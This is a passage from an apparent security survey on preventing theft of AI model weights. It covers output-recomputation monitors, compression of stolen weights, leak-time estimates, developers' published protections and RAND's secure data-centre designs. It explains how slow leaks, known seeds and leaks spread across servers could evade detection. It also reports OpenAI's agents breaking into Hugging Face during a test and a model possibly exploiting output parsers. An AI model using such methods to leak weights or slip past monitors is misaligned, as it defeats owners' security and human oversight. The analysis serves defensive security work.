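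The 0.5% bound comes from ordinary prompts. An attacker with a customer account could look for prompts that produce more near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much this would help, and they did not test speculative decoding (section 4), some forms of which would let an intruder send out more data through responses.

### What the verification depends on

Recomputing answers protects the weights only under several conditions:

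- The verification server runs the correct code and does not itself give a thief a way out.
- The log contains every answer exactly as it left the data centre.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- The intruder can't choose the seeds.
- The intruder has no other channel, such as the timing of the answers or physical access to the machines.

The verification server needs a full copy of the model, so this defence adds another component that holds the weights. But the server is easier to protect than an inference server, because no customer is waiting for it and it only has to send out a verdict. It is harder to guarantee that the log matches what was sent, because an intruder who controls both the gateway and a model server might be able to record one answer and send another.

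The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its threat model lets outside attackers choose them, but an appendix assumes they can't and warns that the guarantees would otherwise "degrade sharply". An owner who adopts the system should therefore follow the paper's recommendation not to let customers set seeds.

Checking a random sample of answers takes less work than checking all of them. If 1% of answers carried stolen data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one such answer, and a sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100.

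### Separating slow leaks from noise

Rinberg and colleagues did not specify how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) took up this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. On the four models they tested, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that differed from the recomputed one. They tried an alarm triggered by the first token the earlier method would label dangerous. It went off in nearly every honest run of 250 answers and completely missed one of the two simulated attackers. The researchers chose this rule themselves, so its failures are evidence against the rule, not against recomputing answers.

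Their own monitor combines evidence from many answers. It looks for mismatches where the expected token was clearly ahead, since rounding rarely explains those. The researchers first measure an upper bound, q, on the share of honest answers that contain such a mismatch. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a number the monitor sets using earlier answers. If the server is honest, A averages no more than q, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the evidence ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. An equal allowance for errors in q brings the overall limit on false alarms to 1%. In practice, the monitor averages seven versions of this calculation,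 each with a different definition of "clearly ahead".

In every simulated run, the monitor detected an attacker who didn't know the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knew the seeds was much harder to detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token in every run of 250 answers, although longer monitoring might have detected it.

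At DeepSeek's volume, a leak at that rate from every server would total about 0.6 GB a day. Stealing 1 TB would take more than four years, or about five months with tenfold compression. But the 32-byte data key (section 3) could leak in about 17 answers of 500 tokens, so model servers should erase the key once they have loaded the model.

The 1% limit applies only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used to measure q. A company that often changes its software would have to measure q again each time.

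### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Companies compress models to run them cheaply, and they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much further a thief can therefore compress a model. They used two small open models with 16 bits per weight and measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

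| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

Repairing the smaller model took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the original amount. The larger model got only 50 million tokens, which may be why it recovered less.

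The abstract claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". These scores support roughly the lower figure, and only for the smaller model. Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3 70B might be compressible 160-fold, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not fully test the resulting model.

The trillion-weight example already uses 8 bits per weight, so 1.15 bits would make it 7 times smaller, not 14. Tenfold compression would require 0.8 bits per weight, which falls between two of the results for the smaller model. Larger models seemed easier to compress when Brown and colleagues compared the weights directly. Tenfold compression is therefore a sensible planning assumption for an owner, although nobody has demonstrated it in these tests on a model of that size.

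Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that change the weights:

- Extra training to resist compression made the weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress.
- Regularly rearranging the weights into equivalent forms is meant to stop a thief from combining pieces taken at different times. The researchers could cheaply undo this for one layer, but found it much harder for a whole model.
- A forensic watermark hides a 128-bit record of the time and server in the weights, so that the owner can trace a stolen copy.

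They favour the watermark, which takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. It can't prevent a theft, and they did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. The watermark test also used only about 1/800 as much training as was needed to repair the smaller compressed model.

### Compressing the answers

The owner can use compression too, to reduce traffic on the link. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, put the same small language model on both sides of the link. The model can predict much of each answer, so the link only has to carry corrections. With add-ons trained for particular topics, this reduced answers to about a tenth of their size as token IDs. The owner could then cut the egress limit to a tenth, which would cancel out a tenfold compression of the weights.

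The paper also describes a more extreme design in which the strongest model never sends any text. A weaker model outside the boundary drafts the answer, then asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so the strong model sends only 10 bits. In tests with Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, this fixed between 7% and 72% of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, depending on the benchmark. But Haiku often did about as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus also had the correct answers for reference, which it wouldn't have in a real service.

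Verification already limits the leak per token, however the link encodes the answer, so compressing the answers as well doesn't multiply the protection. A lower egress limit is mainly useful as a backup in case verification fails, since a simple device that counts bytes can enforce it. Compression also requires both sides to reproduce the small model's calculations exactly, so a rounding difference could make an answer unreadable.

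### Many servers, each leaking a little

An intruder who controls many servers can send a different part of the weights from each one. The verification paper by Rinberg and colleagues gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the model. In the time estimate, B is the combined traffic of all the compromised servers. If the 80 hosts from section 4 share 1 TB of traffic equally and verification leaves 0.5% of it usable, the times are:

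| Compromised hosts | No compression | Tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 years | 4.4 years |
| 8 | 5.5 years | 200 days |
| 80 | 200 days | 20 days |

Spreading the theft over many servers could evade an alarm that monitors each server separately, but not a limit on their total traffic. A flaw in a shared software image (section 4) could make the last row realistic. The owner should therefore combine the traffic counts and evidence from all copies of the model. This is harder when another company runs some of the copies and keeps the logs.

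### Images, voice and video

Richer media increase the outbound traffic that the owner must allow. Brown and colleagues consider a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. They assume a thief has up to 200,000 customer accounts and can use up to a tenth of the data those accounts receive to carry the weights. The times below are calculated from these two upper limits.

| Each account receives daily | Data per account | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
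|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 kB | 16 years | 6 months |
| The text and one image | 1.5 MB | 4 months | 4 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

These figures are pessimistic because they assume that nobody recomputes the answers and that the weights are compressed 32-fold, which would probably damage the model noticeably. Still, with video, the theft could be over before anyone had time to respond.

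Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce the final media. The language model can send a short text description to an image generator, so the language model's own link stays narrow. The generator's weights sit next to a much wider link, but they are separate and usually less valuable. This separation doesn't work for a model that produces images or speech directly. Rinberg and colleagues also tested their verification only on text.

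### Is a slow theft still worthwhile?

A thief who can copy the weights in 20 days will usually finish before the owner replaces the model. If the copy takes 200 days, the owner may replace the model partway through, leaving the thief with parts of two models that don't fit together. Delay alone may not be enough, though, because dangerous knowledge in a model can outlast the model's commercial value (section 3).

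Slowing the theft down also helps only if somebody notices the intruder. If the probability of detection is p each day, a thief who needs T days has a (1 − p)ᵀ chance of finishing before being detected. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1% a day, which would give the thief an 82% chance of success even over 200 days. At 1% a day, the chance would be 13% over 200 days and 82% over 20. The formula doesn't account for faster leaks being easier to notice, but it gives the owner a reason to spend money on finding intruders as well as on narrowing the link.

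## What have AI developers published about their own designs?

AI developers have published fairly little about where the weights sit in their own services, and most of the defences described so far come from research papers, product guides and general advice. Anthropic's 2025 account of its loader seems to be the only one from a leading developer that assigns the weights, the keys and the code to particular components. OpenAI proposed a set of protections in 2024, but its 2026 statements, including the security section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, mostly name kinds of protection without explaining where they apply. Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft have described their own confidential AI services, which they designed mainly to hide users' data.

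| Design | What holds plaintext weights? | Who releases the key? | Who can change the code? | Must the owner trust the operator? | Can outsiders check? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loader (2025) | Loader and accelerator | A key server, after attestation | Anthropic's engineers, after review | Yes, for the building and the hypervisor | Not yet | In development in 2025 |
| OpenAI's six measures (2024) | Authorised GPUs | Not stated | Not stated | Less than usual | Through future audits | Proposed |
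| OpenAI's controls for Astra (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No | In use |
| Google's Private AI Compute (2025) | Google's TPU servers | Unclear | Google | Same company | Partly, through an outside audit | Deployed |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) | Apple's servers | Unclear | Apple | Same company | Partly, through some source code and a research environment | Deployed |
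| Meta's Private Processing (2025) | Meta's confidential machines | Unclear | Meta | Same company | Partly, through two outside audits | Deployed |
| Microsoft's confidential inferencing (2024) | Confidential machines in Azure | Unclear | Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Preview in 2024 |

The third column refers to the key that decrypts the weights. The last four companies write mostly about the keys that protect users' requests, so several of their entries are inferred from who runs the servers.

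### Anthropic's loader

Anthropic's loader (section 2) is a small program in its own virtual machine. It decrypts the weights and appears to the rest of the inference server as a virtual accelerator that runs only signed programs. The key server must distinguish a genuine loader from a fake one, so Anthropic says the loader's environment should have encrypted memory that the hardware isolates from other programs, disabled debugging tools, and cryptographic proof that the machine is running the right code.

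Anthropic can get the last two from widely available technology. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security component that records a hash of each stage of the machine's startup and reports the final result to the key server. The report shows whether the loader is isolated as expected, is running signed and reviewed code, and has debugging switched off.

Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. Until they were, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the physical data centre and the hypervisor. A rented virtual machine also usually has a virtual TPM provided by the cloud company. A dishonest provider might therefore be able to read the loader's memory or forge the evidence that the key server checks.

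The loader therefore puts a trust boundary between the weights and Anthropic's fast-changing server software, but not between the weights and the cloud company. This is probably the right boundary to build first, because intruders have broken into AI companies through flawed model servers and stolen staff credentials, while there seems to be no public case of a cloud company stealing a customer's model.

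The trusted computing base includes both the loader and every signed program it still accepts, because those programs contain the model's calculations and work directly on the weights. The loader itself can stay small because it sends these programs to the accelerator without needing any details of the model's architecture. If an old program has a flaw, an attacker on the untrusted side could submit it again, as with the retired enclaves in section 3. Anthropic does not explain how it withdraws a signature.

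Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that every party must be able to audit the source code of the protected program, either because the model owner and the service provider own it jointly or because it is open source. Publishing this code should reveal little, since they also advise against putting any of the model owner's secrets in it. The loader does not meet this standard for outside review; Anthropic has so far described only reviews by its own engineers.

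Anthropic is exploring an arrangement in which other parties validate the code and run independent key servers. The arrangement is meant to protect users' data, but a model's owner could apply the same idea to the weights by splitting the data key between two key servers under different management. A bribed administrator of one server could then release only half of the key.

As it stood in 2025, the design would also fall short of RAND's top levels, SL4 and SL5. For these, RAND's 2024 report asks for a TEE with physical protection (section 7) and a key that stays inside it (section 3). According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, the report also requires the code in the TEE to be fixed in advance, audited and signed. Anthropic's loader meets much of the code requirement, but it gets its keys from a separate server and leaves physical security to the cloud company. The summary is probably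 reliable, since Pattern Labs (now Irregular) says its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

Since then, Anthropic's main public security commitments have concerned the level of protection rather than the design. Its policy, rewritten in February 2026, still requires at least ASL-3 security for certain models (section 8), which a company could achieve with or without the loader. It is unclear whether the loader has gone into service.

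### OpenAI's plans in 2024

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* had proposed an even narrower boundary. The first of its six security measures is trusted computing for accelerators. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, GPUs would prove their identity cryptographically, the weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto a GPU, and only authorised GPUs could decrypt them. This resembles the single-TEE method in section 3, which removes the main processor's software from the trusted computing base.

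Two of the other measures also affect the weights. In one, OpenAI wanted AI systems to be able to run offline, and wanted tenants separated well enough that flaws in the cloud provider's infrastructure could not compromise a model. In the other, it suggested constant monitoring of the data centre, a ban on data storage media there, and research into tamper-evident systems and remote "kill switches". The last three measures were audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and continuing research.

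OpenAI presented these measures as goals that would "require research, investment, and commitment", and offered $1 million in grants. The first goal has proved difficult. Nvidia's confidential GPUs still normally need a second TEE on the main processor (section 7), so software on that processor can handle the plaintext weights.

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, also from 2024, covers the supercomputers that OpenAI was already using to train its models. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes the main parts of the system. It used Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a tool called AccessManager gave researchers temporary permissions limited to what they needed. Changes to the infrastructure required approval from several people. Extra protections for unreleased weights included multi-party approval for access,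 private network links, limits on outgoing traffic, and detection methods that OpenAI kept secret.

These controls addressed both ways an engineer could get the weights through Kubernetes. One approval process covered direct access to the files, and another covered changes to the systems that control what code runs beside them. However, the 2024 description is weak evidence of how OpenAI protected the weights behind ChatGPT, because it covers a training cluster, which serves a few hundred or a few thousand researchers, while a production service takes requests from anybody with an account.

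### OpenAI's controls for Astra

Two events in summer 2026 led OpenAI to tighten its security. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, and early results suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", isolated test environments, and tighter limits on network access. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

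OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives more detail about the research environment. OpenAI designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough for an attacker to reach the internet or other internal networks without authorisation. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. Both changes help with the problem of common flaws described in section 4, where a single break-in gives access to every host.

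OpenAI also requires stronger sandboxes for software that an attacker could compromise through the model's output. A highly capable model could write an answer that exploits a bug in a program that reads its output, such as the code that recognises tool calls. It might do this on its own initiative or because a customer asked it to. An owner who moves the input parsers described in Section 5 away from the weights should therefore move the output parsers too.

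These requirements slowed OpenAI's own work. Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, and according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run only on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place. A company would be unlikely to accept such delays for rules it didn't enforce. But the delays provide little information about how the weights are protected, because most of the published requirements are meant to stop a model from getting out of its environment. Some of them also make the weights harder to steal, since a thief inside the research network would face the same barriers.

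In the system card released with Astra on 3 September, OpenAI reports that it protects Astra's checkpoints with encryption and enhanced access controls. For its systems in general, it lists restrictions on outgoing data, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, and "dedicated detections and controls" against theft of the weights.

This description fits both a strong design with attested key release (section 3) and a weak one in which any model server can fetch the key with an ordinary service account. OpenAI does not say which component decrypts the checkpoints or who can change the rules for releasing the key. It is also unclear whether all the controls apply to the copies of OpenAI's models that run in other companies' clouds.

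The system card describes one kind of program that probably runs beside the weights. Activation classifiers, which section 2 called probes, read Astra's internal activations while it generates an answer. If they find signs of harmful content, the service pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model, and each update needs the same review as any other code beside the weights.

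OpenAI appears to be working on stronger hardware protection. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, mentions a team responsible for key management, trusted hardware enclaves and confidential computing on GPUs. The advertisement shows that OpenAI is investing in this technology, but not that its production servers use it. OpenAI also promises in its security terms for data centres abroad that nobody will gain access without its direct approval (section 8), but this does not establish whether production servers use the technology either.

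### Services that protect users' data

Apple, Google and Meta each run a service designed to keep the company from reading users' requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests that need more computing power than a phone has. Meta launched Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp in 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs on its TPUs, in November 2025. As with Cohere's service (section 8), the user's device typically checks an attestation before it encrypts and sends the request.

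In September 2024, Microsoft offered a preview of confidential inferencing on Azure using Whisper, a speech recognition model whose weights OpenAI had already published. Meta was also publishing the weights of its main models when it launched Private Processing. So neither company had much reason to design its service to prevent weight theft.

These services can still make the weights safer. The weights and prompts must be in the same accelerator's memory during inference, so a barrier that stops administrators from reading the prompts there will generally stop them from reading the weights too. But this protection starts only when the weights enter the protected environment. A company could leave a plaintext copy of the model in ordinary storage without giving its users a reason to object, because every prompt would still be confidential.

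The two uses also differ in who makes the final check. To protect weights, the owner's key server checks the machine and withholds the key if the software is wrong, while to protect prompts, the user's device makes the check and withholds the request. A malicious server could load the model without receiving any requests, so to protect the weights, the release of their key must depend on attestation.

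Outside scrutiny, by contrast, helps with both. If users' devices accept only software whose hash the company has published, an insider who adds a weight-copying program to the servers that handle real requests must also publish the altered software's hash. But outsiders can use that evidence only if they can match the hash to source code, and as of late 2025 neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds. Google had published a summary of an audit by NCC Group but no source code. Trail of Bits, which audited Meta's service, rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem because changing a single instruction could add a back door.

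Apple's defences against physical attacks protect weights less fully than prompts. Apple takes X-ray and optical images of its circuit boards during manufacture and later checks a sample of the machines in service. These checks could reveal a device like the one used in the TEE.fail attack, if it was still attached, so they protect both weights and prompts. Apple also prevents an attacker from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. This protects prompts well, because one machine receives only a small share of them, but every machine that serves a model holds the same weights, so a thief can attack whichever is easiest to reach.

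Protecting users' data can make it harder to protect the weights. The recomputation method in section 10 needs a log of questions and answers, but a private service is designed to keep no record that anyone could read. An owner could run the recomputation in a second TEE and let only the result leave. Meta already runs a safety check on WhatsApp summaries inside a TEE, so the general approach is feasible.

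OpenAI may face this problem too. In 2025, while fighting a court order to hand over 20 million user chats in a copyright case, it wrote that its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on users' devices so that nobody else could read them, not "even OpenAI".

### Developers that publish targets or nothing

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets security targets for its strongest models by matching dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. The 2025 version recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google meant these recommendations for the whole field, since one company's precautions achieve much less if someone steals a similar model from a competitor.

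This kind of target shows which attackers Google wants to withstand, but not which components hold the weights. Google designs the accelerator, runs the data centre and trains the model, so it is better placed than most developers to build a narrow boundary. It could add weight protection to the TPU without waiting for a supplier.

SpaceXAI and the French developer Mistral appear to have published no design that answers the questions in the table. The closest thing for SpaceXAI is Nvidia's claim, in its marketing material, that SpaceXAI uses confidential computing to protect its weights (section 3). DeepSeek has much less to explain because it releases its weights publicly.

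A company that publishes nothing may still have good security, and it may be withholding details that would help attackers. But outsiders have no common standard for comparing companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that none of the most widely used security standards was designed for training AI models. Developers and data centre operators therefore either treat their buildings like ordinary data centres or improvise their own rules, which outsiders cannot easily assess.

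### RAND's controls for SL3

The foundation recommended adapting SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for the US government, to AI. It suggested treating checkpoint storage as highly privileged, since a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and putting the management systems in the most sensitive class of network. Its analysis covered only data centres that one company owns and uses for training.

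RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published six months later, applies this approach to the theft of weights. It adapts 262 controls from the NIST catalogue to counter 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. The controls are meant to defend against organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step over six to 12 months.

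Outsiders cannot check the companies' current security against RAND's list, because the companies publish categories of controls rather than individual ones. Anthropic has mentioned more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, but that number does not show how much of RAND's list it has completed, because a company may count an access system as one control where RAND counts ten.

SL3 is meant to stop insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 has excluded "sophisticated insiders" from its scope since May 2025 (section 8). A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. OpenAI's published controls against outsiders and insiders seem to be the right types, but OpenAI gives too little detail to judge their strength.

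The RAND framework could be useful even if no company publishes its results, because an auditor could work through it and report only whether the company had passed. This would also make it easier to test whether Google has met its target of SL3 for some models. However, the auditor would need a map of the system as well as a list of controls. For example, an auditor who checks that two people approve every software update also needs to know which updates can reach the weights.

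### An inference data centre for SL5

RAND's other August report deals with the most capable attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built facility that would protect a trained model at SL5. The design depends on three main techniques:

- **Strict partitions** divide the facility into parts with different levels of trust.
- **Data diodes** are links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A simple one is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other.
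- **Formally verified protocols** control what passes between partitions. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit does what its specification requires.

The reason for the partitions is to keep the weights away from everything that talks to the outside world. A natural arrangement would put the accelerators and the plaintext weights in an inner partition, with the gateway, the billing system and the parsers outside it. Since a service has to receive questions and return answers, the inner partition would need two diodes, one for each direction:

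1. The outer partition converts a question into tokens and sends them through the inbound diode.
2. A small verified program in the inner partition checks that the message contains only valid token numbers.
3. The accelerators generate an answer.
4. A second verified program checks the format and size of the answer and releases it through the outbound diode.

An intruder in the gateway could still send malicious questions to the accelerators, but could not open an ordinary two-way connection to them. The inbound link also could not be used by an intruder on the accelerators to send anything back.

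The outbound diode lets data out, so it does not stop weights from leaving. The owner would still need to limit the amount of data and check its contents (section 10). A specialised facility has an advantage here because it serves fewer people. If it gave 100,000 answers a day of 2 kB each, it would send out 0.2 GB daily. At that rate, stealing 1 TB would take almost 14 years, or about 16 months with tenfold compression, even if the thief could use every byte.

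Formal verification is practical for these checks because they are simple. Engineers could prove properties of a program that confirms every token number is below 150,000, but not of a whole model server with its video decoders. Anthropic's loader similarly puts a small trusted program between the weights and a large untrusted one. But Anthropic relies on several engineers to review the code, and reviewers can miss a mistake that a proof would rule out. A proof still covers only what its specification includes, so it might not prevent a leak through the timing of the answers or the power supply.

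RAND accepts that such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These limits protect the weights directly. Fixed software removes most of the control plane's indirect access to the weights, because nobody can install a new program remotely. Restricted physical access helps against attacks such as TEE.fail, which current processors cannot prevent.

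A commercial developer would find the same limits hard to accept. OpenAI updates its safety classifiers for each model, and Anthropic expects most of its inference server to change frequently. With fixed software, even an urgent fix might have to wait for a controlled visit to the machines. Limited connectivity would also make it hard to offer agents that browse the web or work in a customer's systems. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

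RAND now claims that a company could build such a facility with proven technology, although in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The two positions are compatible because the new design avoids the hardest requirement, a service that is always open to the public. Data diodes and formally verified software have existed for many years, but a facility built from them might still not work or keep out a determined state. RAND recommends starting with a detailed design and a prototype.
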